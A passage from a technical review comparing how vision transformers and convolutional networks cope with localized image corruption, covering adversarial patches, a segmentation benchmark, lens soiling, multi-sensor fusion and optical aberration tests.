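| Body patch, optimized | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Face patch, clean image | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Body patch, noisy | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Smoothing takes some weight from the optimized patch, but it also takes weight from the face in a clean image and gives more to grass and sky. It nearly triples the weight of the noisy patch, so it could protect against attack while making the effects of natural corruption slightly worse. When Gu and colleagues tested smoothing against optimized patches, it made the transformer more robust at every temperature they tried, and they report that it rarely reduced accuracy on clean images.

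They also argue that smoothing keeps a patch's numbers closer to their clean values. That can be true under a strong attack, but not in general. If the attacker changes almost nothing, ordinary attention gives almost exactly the clean result, while smoothing still changes it.

Training a network to spread its attention more evenly from the start may avoid this drawback. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) penalized a transformer during training when all its patches put their weight on the same few others, and averaged each patch with its neighbours. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 46.1 to 43.7, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.9% to 84.3%. To defend against attacks, *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) filters the image itself to suppress suspicious regions. The paper reports 79.8% accuracy on clean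 images and 46.3% with four optimized patches, each covering 1% of the image. That is much better than a fooling rate of 100%, but the model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

### Is attention really the cause?

Gu and colleagues' first evidence comes from attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers into one map of the image. In these maps, DeiT put less weight on naturally corrupted patches that covered the object and more on optimized patches. Attention rollout does not work for ResNets, so they used a different method to map those, and differences between the DeiT and ResNet maps could come partly from the choice of method.

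They also measured gradients, which indicate how strongly each pixel affects the answer. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the optimized patch for 8.3% of patches on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet-50. The patch accounted for only about 2% of DeiT-small's total gradient. Although this is four times the patch's share of the area, it is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind Smoothed Attention that an attacked patch receives nearly all the weight. They had no such measurement for natural corruption because the gradients were too noisy to interpret.

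Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a classifier's answer, can miss real differences between networks. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that differed greatly in how they responded to noise on the object and noise on the background, but the networks' saliency maps overlapped with the objects about equally well.

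A patch affects the others through its weight and its value, the list of numbers that the weight multiplies. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that when an attack follows the gradient of the final error, as Gu and colleagues' did, the gradient through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Such an attack could therefore succeed mostly by changing the patch's value, with little change in its weight.

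Gu and colleagues attacked MLP-Mixer, which divides images into the same kind of patches but has no attention. One optimized patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within small windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. These results suggest that attention across the whole image is a likely cause of the weakness to optimized patches, although the networks also differ in other ways.

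The case is weaker for natural corruption, because Gu and colleagues ran those variants only under attack. Moayeri and colleagues provide some indirect support. They used outlines drawn by paid workers to add Gaussian noise either to the object or to everything else, and measured how much more a network depends on the object:

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

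Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is $\frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$, where $a_{\text{bg}}$ is accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ is accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their mean. A network that scores 90% with noise on the background and 70% with noise on the object has an RFS of 0.5. As the noise grew stronger, RFS rose in transformers but stayed about level in ResNets, which is what one would expect if transformers give a noisy background less weight. RFS is calculated from measured accuracy, so it doesn't depend on how a saliency map is drawn.

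However, noise does not always lower a patch's attention weight. When Guo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a whole image, the set of patches with high weights sometimes changed completely. This shows that attention has no general ability to ignore noise. It is still consistent with the explanation for partly corrupted images, because whole-image noise leaves no clean patches for attention to shift to.

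A network can cope with missing patches without using attention. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blacked out random patches of input images to test RepLKNet, a convolutional network whose filters span 31 by 31 positions instead of the usual three by three. Typical convolutional networks failed badly once half the image was gone, but RepLKNet did about as well as a vision transformer, and better when very little of the image remained. Combining information over a wide area may matter more than attention for handling missing patches.

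### Scattered squares and continuous areas

A smear of grease does not line up with the grid of patches that a transformer divides an image into. In Gu and colleagues' main test, each corrupted square covers exactly one input patch, so every other patch is clean. DeiT kept its advantage under natural corruption with larger blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but those blocks still followed the grid. When the researchers moved optimized patches from grid-aligned to random positions, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, so alignment matters for optimized patches.

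The grid also matters when parts of the image are missing. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) blacked out randomly chosen squares of different sizes. Black squares are not a natural corruption, but they allow a clean test of the grid. The table shows accuracy in percent with half the image removed. All four networks score between 96% and 98% on the same images when intact. ConvNeXt is a modernized convolutional network from 2022.

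| Size of squares (pixels) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2.4 | 74.4 | 85.1 | 92.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.6 | 37.9 | 25.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 × 4 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 × 1 | 11.9 | 31.8 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

ViT-S, a standard vision transformer, is 11 points ahead of ConvNeXt-S when the squares match its input patches and 12 points behind when they are half as wide. This may be because the smaller squares leave it very few clean patches to attend to. Removing half of the 16-pixel squares leaves half of the patches untouched, but each patch contains four 8-pixel squares, so removing half of those at random leaves only about one patch in 16 untouched. Swin, whose input patches are four pixels wide, stays well ahead until the squares shrink to single pixels. The patch grid can't be the whole explanation, since ConvNeXt-S also lost 36 points between the first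 two rows.

The ResNet-50 column also shows how much of the usual gap between designs comes from the age of the convolutional network. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that with half of the input patches blacked out, DeiT-small still classified 70% of images correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1%. Three years later, a newer convolutional network kept most of its accuracy in almost the same test. Gu and colleagues also found a much smaller gap when they matched the training, though a corrupted patch usually keeps some information, unlike one that is blacked out.

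Few classification studies corrupt a single continuous area of the image. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested photographs of 18 types of vehicle partly covered with grey, either as one area growing from the left edge or as scattered specks one to three pixels wide. The researchers raised the coverage from 0% to 100% in steps of 5% and reported the average accuracy over all steps as a percentage of accuracy on clean images.

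| CLIP model | Clean accuracy | One growing area | Scattered specks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x4 | 34.8 | 72.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.8 | 74.8 | 60.0 |

The continuous area did much less harm than specks covering the same amount of the image, and the transformer's large advantage over the convolutional network nearly disappeared. The remaining 2.6-point gap could be chance, because the test set has only about 30 photographs per vehicle type and van Woerden and colleagues ran each test once. The convolutional network is a ResNet, so newer convolutional networks may not show the same gap under specks. Newer and larger transformers in the same study coped better with specks. From the smallest Perception Encoder model (90 million parameters) to the largest (1.9 billion), the score rose from 47.4 to 71.4 with specks and from 68.9 to 78.6 with one continuous area.

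These results fit the clean-patch explanation, since a large corrupted area leaves the rest of the image intact while scattered specks damage nearly every patch. They also suggest that experiments with scattered corruption could overstate the harm from a smear that covers the same share of the image, if the smear misses the object.

The effect of corruption that does cover the object is less clear. Malik and colleagues also removed the input patches that contained most of the object, as estimated by another vision model. With half of this foreground content gone, ConvNeXt-S got 90.1% right, ViT-S 85.3% and ResNet-50 44.8%. Half of the foreground content can lie in a small part of the picture, so this is not the same as removing half the image. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) tested photographs of objects partly hidden behind others and found transformers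 most accurate at every level of occlusion. They were also most accurate with nothing hidden, so their lead is not specific to occlusion. Objects visible only through gaps in fences or leaves were especially hard for the models, much as objects covered by scattered specks were.

Large vision-language models inherit some of this tolerance, since most of them use a vision transformer to process the image. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) repeated the missing-patch test on such models and found that they still performed fairly well.

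The test closest to a smeared lens comes from object detection. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) blurred a central area in images of vehicles taken from drones. The baseline detector kept 95.8% of its performance with a quarter of the image blurred, 93.0% with half blurred and 90.1% with all of it blurred. These losses are small, but blurring half the image caused about 70% of the loss from blurring all of it, compared with 19% for DeiT-small and 37% for ResNet-50 in Gu and colleagues' experiment. The task probably explains part of the difference, because a classifier can name a dog from whichever half of it is sharp, while a detector has to find every vehicle, including those under the blur.

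## Does a corrupted region spoil the reading of the clean parts of a scene?

When grease on the lens blurs part of a street scene, a segmentation model will probably mislabel some of the blurred pixels. It may also mislabel pixels in the sharp part of the image, because it uses a pixel's surroundings to decide its class. For example, a flat grey surface could be road or sidewalk, and a car on it is a good clue that it is road. If grease hides the car, the model loses that clue and may label the surface as sidewalk.

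In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) measured how much UPerNet, a segmentation network built on ResNet-50, relies on other objects in a scene when it labels a region. They erased one object at a time from photographs, filled the gap with plausible background, and compared the network's labels for the rest of the scene before and after. Erasing a car changed the score for road by more than a set threshold in 21% of cases and the score for sidewalk in 22%. Changes in either direction counted, so some could be improvements, but in several of the paper's examples a small edit ruined the labels of a distant area.

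Unedited photographs provide similar evidence. UPerNet's intersection over union for road was 0.86 in images with cars and 0.68 in images without, and for sidewalk it was 0.67 and 0.40. Dependence on cars probably caused part of the gap, because training on images with objects erased raised the scores on car-free images to 0.72 for road and 0.46 for sidewalk and hardly changed the scores on images with cars. Streets without cars may also be harder for other reasons.

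The network's calculations can also spread the damage, whatever the corrupted region contains. PSPNet, another convolutional network, averages its features over large areas, up to the whole image, and passes the averages on to every pixel. Suppose a feature averages 2 in each half of a clean image, and noise over one half raises its average there to 8. The whole-image average becomes 5, and the network combines that 5 with the features of the clean pixels.

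### How the benchmark draws its regions

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this kind of spread. They divided each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images into blocks of 256 by 256 pixels and corrupted each block independently with probability $r$, the corruption ratio.

The ratio is therefore an average, and individual images can differ from it. An image at the original resolution of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has 32 blocks. With $r = 0.5$, a random draw would select 13 to 19 of them in most images, or 41% to 59% of the area. The researchers resized the images to save computation, which probably left fewer blocks and made the selected share vary more. They repeated the natural-corruption tests with five random draws, using the same five for every model, and averaged the results.

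They tested 14 models, all fast enough for many real-time uses. Twelve are convolutional: three versions of BiSeNet, three of PIDNet, two each of DDRNet and DeepLabv3, and one each of ICNet and PSPNet. The other two, SegFormer-B0 and the larger SegFormer-B1, are vision transformers. They used all of the models already trained, so the models may differ in training as well as in design.

### Accuracy inside and outside the region

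For an image with mask $M$, let $\hat y_i$ be the predicted class of pixel $i$ and $y_i$ the correct one. The benchmark uses two accuracies:

$$A_M = \frac{\sum_i M_i\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]}{\sum_i M_i}, \qquad A_{\overline M} = \frac{\sum_i (1-M_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]}{\sum_i (1-M_i)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. $A_M$ is the accuracy inside the corrupted region, which measures how well a model can still label damaged pixels, perhaps with help from the clean ones around them. $A_{\overline M}$ is the accuracy outside that region, and a drop in it means that the corruption also harms predictions on clean pixels.

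Suppose a 15-pixel image has six corrupted pixels. If a model correctly labels three of them and eight of the nine clean pixels, its accuracy is 50% inside the corrupted region and 89% outside it. Reporting only the overall accuracy, 73%, would hide this difference.

Models also differ in how accurate they are on clean images. The relative corruption error (RCE) allows for this by dividing the loss of accuracy in a region by the clean accuracy in the same region:

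$$\text{RCE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

An RCE of 0 means no loss, and an RCE of 1 means that the model gets nothing right there any more.

These formulas give every pixel the same weight, but the scores in the benchmark's main table are probably averages over classes. The table labels its clean scores "MAcc", and *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) uses that abbreviation for accuracy averaged over classes. The clean scores, 71% to 83%, also look too low to be the share of pixels labelled correctly, since good segmentation models usually get well over 90% of Cityscapes pixels right. In a class average, traffic signs count as much as the road, although they cover far fewer pixels, so an accuracy of 42% needn't mean that 58% of the pixels are wrong.

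### Noise over half of the scene

Models differ most clearly under Gaussian noise. At severity 5 and a corruption ratio of 0.5, SegFormer-B1 falls from 80.9% on clean images to 42.2% inside the corrupted region and 77.7% outside it. PSPNet, which is slightly more accurate on clean images at 81.6%, falls to 15.6% inside and 59.8% outside.

The table does not list clean accuracy for each region, so the calculations here use the whole-image figure instead. This should be a good approximation, because random blocks cover much the same mix of content as the rest of the scene. For SegFormer-B1, the RCE is about (80.9 − 42.2) / 80.9 = 0.48 inside and (80.9 − 77.7) / 80.9 = 0.04 outside. For PSPNet, it is about 0.81 inside and 0.27 outside. The next table gives the same calculation for seven of the 14 models.

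| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Inside (%) | Outside (%) | RCE inside | RCE outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 42.2 | 77.7 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 34.8 | 73.0 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| BiSeNet (ResNet-101) | 82.3 | 22.4 | 70.7 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 15.6 | 59.8 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| DeepLabv3 (ResNet) | 80.6 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| DDRNet23 | 83.2 | 13.7 | 59.8 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
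| PIDNet-S | 80.0 | 12.2 | 52.8 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

A corrupted region does spoil the reading of the clean parts, and for most of these networks the effect is large. All 12 convolutional models lost between 12 and 27 percentage points on unchanged pixels. The region covers about half of the scene, so roughly a quarter of PSPNet's total loss of accuracy falls outside it, compared with about 8% for SegFormer-B1.

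Agnihotri and colleagues leave severity 5 out of their own segmentation tests because they consider it too strong. The pattern is weaker but still present at severity 3, where the outside RCE is about 0.02 for SegFormer-B1 and 0.13 for PSPNet.

Clean accuracy would have predicted these results poorly. DDRNet23 has the highest clean score of all 14 models, yet outside the noisy blocks it is 13 points behind SegFormer-B0, whose clean score is four points lower. This seems to conflict with earlier work. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) found that more accurate models were usually more robust to corruption. But that study centred on variants of one design, DeepLabv3+, and the benchmark of localized corruption mostly shows the same pattern within a single family. The three BiSeNets have clean accuracies of 70.6%, 78.0% and 82.3%, and they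 score 43.4%, 62.4% and 70.7% outside the noisy blocks.

### Snow and brightness

The transformers' advantage inside the corrupted region depends on the type of corruption. The table shows accuracy in percent at severity 5, again with half of the image corrupted.

| Model | Snow, inside | Snow, outside | Brightness, inside | Brightness, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 21.1 | 74.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 |
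| SegFormer-B0 | 19.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 75.7 |
| DeepLabv3 (MobileNet) | 25.2 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 69.4 |
| DeepLabv3 (ResNet) | 22.3 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| BiSeNet (ResNet-101) | 19.8 | 68.2 | 53.7 | 74.1 |
| PSPNet | 11.6 | 60.4 | 49.1 | 71.6 |

In the snow-covered region, all 14 models do badly, and the best is a small convolutional network, DeepLabv3 with a MobileNet backbone. No model consistently leads under the brightness corruption. SegFormer-B1 leads narrowly inside the region at severity 5, DeepLabv3 with ResNet at severity 3, and DDRNet23 at severity 1.

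Outside the region, SegFormer-B1 is the most accurate model under both corruptions at severities 3 and 5. At severity 1, a few convolutional models match or beat it under brightness because they start from higher clean accuracy. The snow results separate two abilities that are mixed together in noise tests, which are recognizing what is under the corruption and keeping the corruption from affecting predictions elsewhere. SegFormer-B1 is no more accurate in the snowy blocks than several convolutional networks, but it loses only 6 points in the clean blocks. The small DeepLabv3 is the most accurate in the snowy blocks but loses 17 points in the clean ones. The two abilities are therefore at least partly distinct, and a test on wholly corrupted images measures only the first.

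Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute SegFormer's strength largely to attention, much as Gu and colleagues did for image classifiers, but their comparison is less controlled. Both transformers they tested belong to one family, and they did not match the transformers' training to that of the other models. Most of the convolutional networks were built for speed, and the choice of network may matter, since a newer convolutional network did far better than an old one in the missing-patch tests on classifiers. The results support choosing SegFormer over these 12 networks for partly corrupted scenes, but they are weaker evidence about transformers in general.

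### How the corruption ratio changes the result

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also varied how much of the image was corrupted at severity 3. With snow over a small region, the two DeepLabv3 models did about as well as SegFormer, both inside and outside the region, but their errors rose faster than SegFormer's as the region grew. With Gaussian noise, SegFormer did clearly better even when the region was small.

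A rise in the error inside the region is informative because a higher ratio changes the surroundings of each affected pixel without corrupting the pixel more strongly. Away from the image border, a block shares a side with four neighbours. The chance that all four are clean is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, at a ratio of 0.1, but only about 6% at 0.5. A corrupted block at a high ratio has few clean neighbours to provide context, so part of the extra error probably comes from losing that context.

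The same arithmetic limits how well the outside accuracy predicts the effect of a single spot on a lens. At a ratio of 0.5, nearly every clean block touches a corrupted one, and no clean pixel is more than 128 pixels from the edge of its own block. The benchmark averages over all clean pixels without recording their distance from the damage, so its results could reflect mislabeled strips along the borders, errors spread over the whole clean area, or both. If most of the errors are near borders, one compact smear would harm the clean area less than scattered blocks with the same total area, because it has less border.

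### How far the blocks resemble real damage

All of these figures come from simulated corruption of one dataset. To test how well simulations predict performance in real conditions, Agnihotri and colleagues compared the scores of models trained on Cityscapes under the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 with the same models' scores on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Averaged over all corruptions, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76, so models that perform well on the simulations also tend to perform well in real conditions.

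The correlation between simulated and real conditions was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between simulated brightness and real night. The snow ranking in the localized corruption benchmark therefore has some support. The low figure for brightness counts less against the benchmark, since the simulation makes an image brighter and night makes it darker. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues give sunlight on part of an image as an example of a localized corruption, and ACDC has no separate test for that. All of these correlations are for whole images, and they reflect how models rank more than how much performance they lose.

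Gaussian noise, which separates the models most, is also the least realistic of the three corruptions. Kamann and Rother's camera-based noise harmed segmentation much less than noise from the standard formula, and sensor noise is not normally confined to a square. A model could also mistake the blocks' sharp edges for the outlines of objects, which may cause errors that a smear would not. The effects of real dirt and water need separate tests.

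The benchmark also treats each image on its own. A car's camera records video, so an object behind a smear may have been visible a second earlier, and software that uses earlier frames could recover some of the missing information. A smear also stays in the same place on the camera, so it could hide the same part of the road ahead for a whole journey. The benchmark draws new blocks for every image and measures neither effect.

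### When the region's pixels are optimized

The ranking of the two designs reverses when an attacker chooses the changes. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues optimized the pixels in a central square 100 or 200 pixels wide, changing each value by at most 16 or 32 out of 255. They counted only errors outside the square, since almost any model gets nearly everything inside it wrong.

With the smaller square, SegFormer's accuracy outside the square fell from 73% to 25% at the lower budget and to 17% at the higher one. At the original resolution, that square would cover about 0.5% of the image. DeepLabv3 with ResNet lost much less accuracy. PSPNet lost a lot of accuracy with the larger square, which fits the way it shares averages across the whole image. Moving the square to the bottom-left corner made little difference to the transformers, so an attacker would not need to place it in the center.

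These are worst-case figures. The researchers ran three attacks on the same square, each aimed at pixels that the earlier ones had left correct, and counted a pixel as wrong if any of the three succeeded, so no single altered image produces all of those errors. But SegFormer is fragile even under a single attack. With the larger square and the lower budget, one attack gave an outside RCE of about 0.6, and five raised it to about 0.95. By comparison, severe noise over half of the image gave the two SegFormers an outside RCE of only 0.04 and 0.08.

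*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2025), however, found SegFormer more robust than the convolutional DeepLabv3+ against the fast gradient sign method, which changes pixels in a single step instead of searching repeatedly. The confined region may explain the difference from the earlier result, but so may the weaker attack, because a single step often misses changes that a longer search would find.

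### Combining both kinds of model

Since SegFormer copes better with noise and the convolutional networks with optimized squares, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried running one of each and mixing their outputs:

$$g_\gamma = \gamma f_1 + (1-\gamma) f_2$$

Here $f_1$ is the convolutional network's list of class probabilities for a pixel, $f_2$ is SegFormer's, and $\gamma$ is a weight between 0 and 1. They paired four convolutional networks with each of the two SegFormers. They compared every mixture with SegFormer on pixels inside noisy blocks, and with the convolutional network on pixels outside an optimized square. They aimed the attacks at the mixture itself.

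At some weights, such as $\gamma = 0.4$, the mixture kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to attack and made considerably fewer errors under noise. The effect was clearest with the DeepLabv3 models. On clean images, a well-chosen mixture was more accurate than the better of its two members.

The paper's text contradicts its formula, so it is unclear which network should get the larger weight. According to the text, raising $\gamma$ makes the mixture more robust to natural corruption and more vulnerable to attack. The formula implies the reverse. Suppose, for example, that the convolutional network gives a noisy road pixel a probability of 0.2 for road and 0.7 for sidewalk, while SegFormer gives 0.9 and 0.05.

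| Weight $\gamma$ | Road | Sidewalk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62 | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31 | Road (correct) |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57 | Sidewalk (wrong) |

In the formula, a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the convolutional network, which is the weaker one under noise. The text and the plotted results most likely use $\gamma$ for SegFormer's share, which would make the recommended mixture 40% SegFormer and 60% convolutional network. If the formula is right, these shares are reversed. The contradiction is in both the published article and the preprint, so anyone who wants to use the method should test a range of weights on their own pair of models. They would also need enough computing power to run both networks on every frame.

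## What do dirt, water and blur on a real lens do to perception?

The square blocks in the segmentation benchmark only roughly imitate dirt on a lens. Real mud may let some light through, and a water drop lets most light through but bends it.

### Why dirt looks soft

A camera focused on the road can't also focus on its own front glass. Each pixel collects light through the whole opening of the lens, so light from one point of a distant scene crosses the glass as a wide beam. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) treats the light a pixel collects as a cone. In this simple model, a speck of dust blocks a share of the light equal to the share of the cone's cross-section it covers.

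For a distant object, the cone is about as wide at the glass as the lens opening. If the opening is 2 mm wide and the speck 0.4 mm, the speck blocks (0.4/2)², or 4%, of the light. Every pixel whose cone contains the whole speck loses 4%, and pixels whose cones contain only part of it lose less. The image therefore shows a faint spot with a gradual edge, shaped like the opening regardless of the speck's shape. Narrowing the opening to 1 mm makes the spot smaller and darker, because the speck now blocks 16% of the light. A patch of mud wider than the opening can block everything at its centre, but its border is still gradual.

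Dirt can also brighten the image. *Removing image artifacts due to dirty camera lenses and thin occluders* (2009) models a layer of dirt that weakens the incoming light and scatters stray light into the camera. A pixel of brightness $x$ becomes $ax+b$, where $a$ is the share of light that gets through and $b$ is the added light. With $a=0.6$ and $b=60$, the brightness of a dark car rises from 40 to 84 and that of the road behind it from 120 to 132. The car is still visible, but the difference in brightness between it and the road has fallen from 80 to 48.

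### Water drops and imperfect lenses

A water drop has a curved surface, so it works as a small, strong lens. It may block very little light, but it bends the light so that a pixel behind it records a different part of the scene than it would through clean glass. A drop can form a tiny upside-down image of the road and sky. That image is blurred because it forms close to the drop, far from the distance at which the camera is focused.

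Even a clean lens blurs the image somewhat. An ideal lens would focus the light from each point of the scene to one point on the sensor, but a real lens spreads it into a small blot, called the point spread function. Departures from the ideal, called aberrations, usually grow towards the edge of the image. Light from straight ahead passes through the lens symmetrically, but light from the side meets the curved surfaces at a slant, so rays through different parts of the lens no longer meet in one place. Commonlands' *Machine Vision Optics Guide* describes two of the resulting aberrations: coma, which gives each point a tail like a comet's, and astigmatism, which brings perpendicular lines into focus at different distances.

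Pasting a square from a blurred photograph into a sharp one does not imitate dirt, water or blur on a real lens well. The usual simulation blurs every point inside the square into the same round spot and leaves everything outside it sharp. With a real lens, the size and direction of the spot change gradually across the image.

### A fault that stays while the scene moves

In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues distinguish static soiling, such as mud that dries quickly, from dynamic soiling, such as water and foam. Even water drops on the lens often stay still or move slowly, whereas falling rain and snow change from frame to frame. This steadiness can help a system recognize that its lens is dirty.

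It also makes some objects much easier to miss than others. A parked car at the roadside moves across the image as the camera approaches, so it soon comes out from behind a small smear. An object on a collision course stays in nearly the same place in the image and mainly grows larger. If the smear covers that place, the object may stay hidden until it appears larger than the smear. Nearly all the tests below use separate images, so they can't measure this.

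### Recording and simulating soiling

The best-known real recordings are in WoodScape, a dataset from fisheye cameras, whose very wide view covers the area within about ten metres of a car. Uřičář and colleagues describe how the team recorded its soiled images by putting a random pattern of dirt on the lens, having the car driven for a while, and repeating this several times. People then outlined the dirt with polygons, which was difficult because its boundary is often unclear.

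Such recordings have no clean version of the same scene, so they can't show how much accuracy the dirt cost. Uřičář and colleagues therefore generated soiling and added it to clean images. One network paints a soiled version $I_s$ of a clean image $I$, and another marks where the dirt is. A smoothing filter then softens the marked area, and a further network restores the full resolution. The final image is

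$$\hat I = (1-m)\cdot I + m\cdot I_s$$

This is the same mixture as in the benchmark of corrupted blocks, except that the mask $m$ can take any value between 0 and 1. At the thin edge of a splash, for example, the mask might be 0.25, so a pixel with brightness 200 in the clean image and 40 in the soiled one would have brightness 160 in the mixture.

The method suits mud better than water, since a convincing drop has to show other parts of the scene. In an informal test, non-experts couldn't tell the generated images from real ones, though experts sometimes could. Dirt that looks real to a person may still not affect a model the way real dirt does. Other simulations are simpler. *CLEAR* (2026), which tests multimodal models, overlays semi-transparent dust, droplets and smears. Volk, Müller and colleagues combine drops on a windshield with falling rain and lower brightness.

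### Soiling and segmentation

Uřičář and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of clean and artificially soiled WoodScape images and set aside a fifth of them for testing. DeepLabV3+, trained on the clean images, had a mean intersection over union of 56.6% on clean test images and 34.8% on soiled ones, a relative drop of 39%. In the same kind of experiment on Cityscapes, the score fell from 38.1% to 26.6%, a relative drop of 30%.

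These losses are large but hard to apply to a good current system, because the clean Cityscapes score is only about half of what Kamann and Rother measured for a model of the same family. It is also unclear how many of the errors lie under the dirt, because the paper describes both treating soiling as an extra, unknown class and using the original labels behind it. If the scoring used the original labels, part of the loss comes from pixels that opaque mud hides completely.

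A model trained on soiled images scored 48.2% on the soiled WoodScape test, while one trained on clean images scored 34.8%. Much of the clean-trained model's drop on soiled images was therefore not due to missing information alone. The better model may have used what was visible through thin dirt, or inferred the hidden road from the road around it. Uřičář and colleagues warn that labels inferred behind dirt are less reliable than labels from a clean view.

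The effect of a dirty or wet lens also depends on the task. In one example, a large water drop covers part of the view, and the system still detects a bus behind it but labels the road in the same area badly. Detection requires enough evidence to place a box around the bus, while segmentation requires labeling the individual pixels correctly.

### Several cameras and other sensors

When dirt blocks one of a car's cameras, another camera might still see what is hidden. The car may also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Kumar, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, to test how much these other sensors help. Its model, Simple-BEV, combines the sensor data into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings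 from above, and marks the areas that contain vehicles.

They damaged the camera images in three ways. The first put a square box at a random place in each image, and the second covered the areas where the views of neighbouring cameras overlap. The third heavily blurred the image inside the shapes of real soiling taken from WoodScape. The table gives intersection over union for vehicles, in percent.

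| Camera images | Cameras only | With radar | With lidar | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47.4 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| Random box | 40.6 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| Overlapping views covered | 45.3 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 62.8 |
| Soiling shapes, blurred | 34.3 | 43.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 |
| Points lost to soiling | 13.1 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 10.0 |

Radar and lidar help mainly by making the map better whether the cameras are clean or dirty. The system with all the sensors scored 54.5 with soiled cameras, while the camera-only system scored 47.4 with clean ones. Soiling lowered the camera-only score by 13 points. Adding radar and lidar together reduced that loss by about three points, and adding radar alone reduced it by only half a point. Kumar and colleagues emphasize the relative loss, which falls from 27.6% with cameras alone to 15.5% with all the sensors. This overstates how much the added sensors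 compensate for soiling, because the system with more sensors also starts from a higher score.

The experiment has no run with only radar and lidar, so it doesn't show how much the soiled images still contributed. It also leaves the other sensors clean, but on a real car, mud that hits a camera might also hit the lidar.

The three kinds of damage also don't show which position or shape is worst, because they may not cover the same area. The soiling shapes may have done the most harm because they were larger. Covering the overlapping views caused only a small loss (2.1 points with cameras alone), even though covering both cameras removes the backup view. Those areas lie at the sides of the images, so they may contain fewer vehicles. With lidar added, this damage did more harm than the random box, but the order was reversed for the other sensor combinations, so differences of a few points are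 weak evidence.

The soiling is only partly realistic. Its binary mask gives it hard edges, and the blur does not darken the image or bend the scene as a water drop would. The result looks most like moisture or a greasy film.

### Do models rank the same under real lens blur?

ImageNet-C's defocus blur spreads every point into a plain disc. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) introduces OpticsBench to test whether this is a good substitute for real optics. Müller and colleagues calculated how four kinds of aberration blur a point, including the differences between red, green and blue light. They matched each blur in size to the disc at the same severity, so differences in accuracy should come mostly from the blur's shape and colour.

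Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, extended the tests and compared the rankings of ImageNet classifiers. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which for a ranking without ties is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs, as unrelated rankings do on average. The table compares the ranking under each aberration with the ranking under the disc at severity 4, and leaves out models trained specially for robustness. The last column follows from the formula.

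| Aberration | $\tau$ | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus with spherical aberration | 0.36 | 68% |
| Astigmatism | 0.34 | 67% |
| Trefoil (a three-cornered blot) | 0.29 | 65% |
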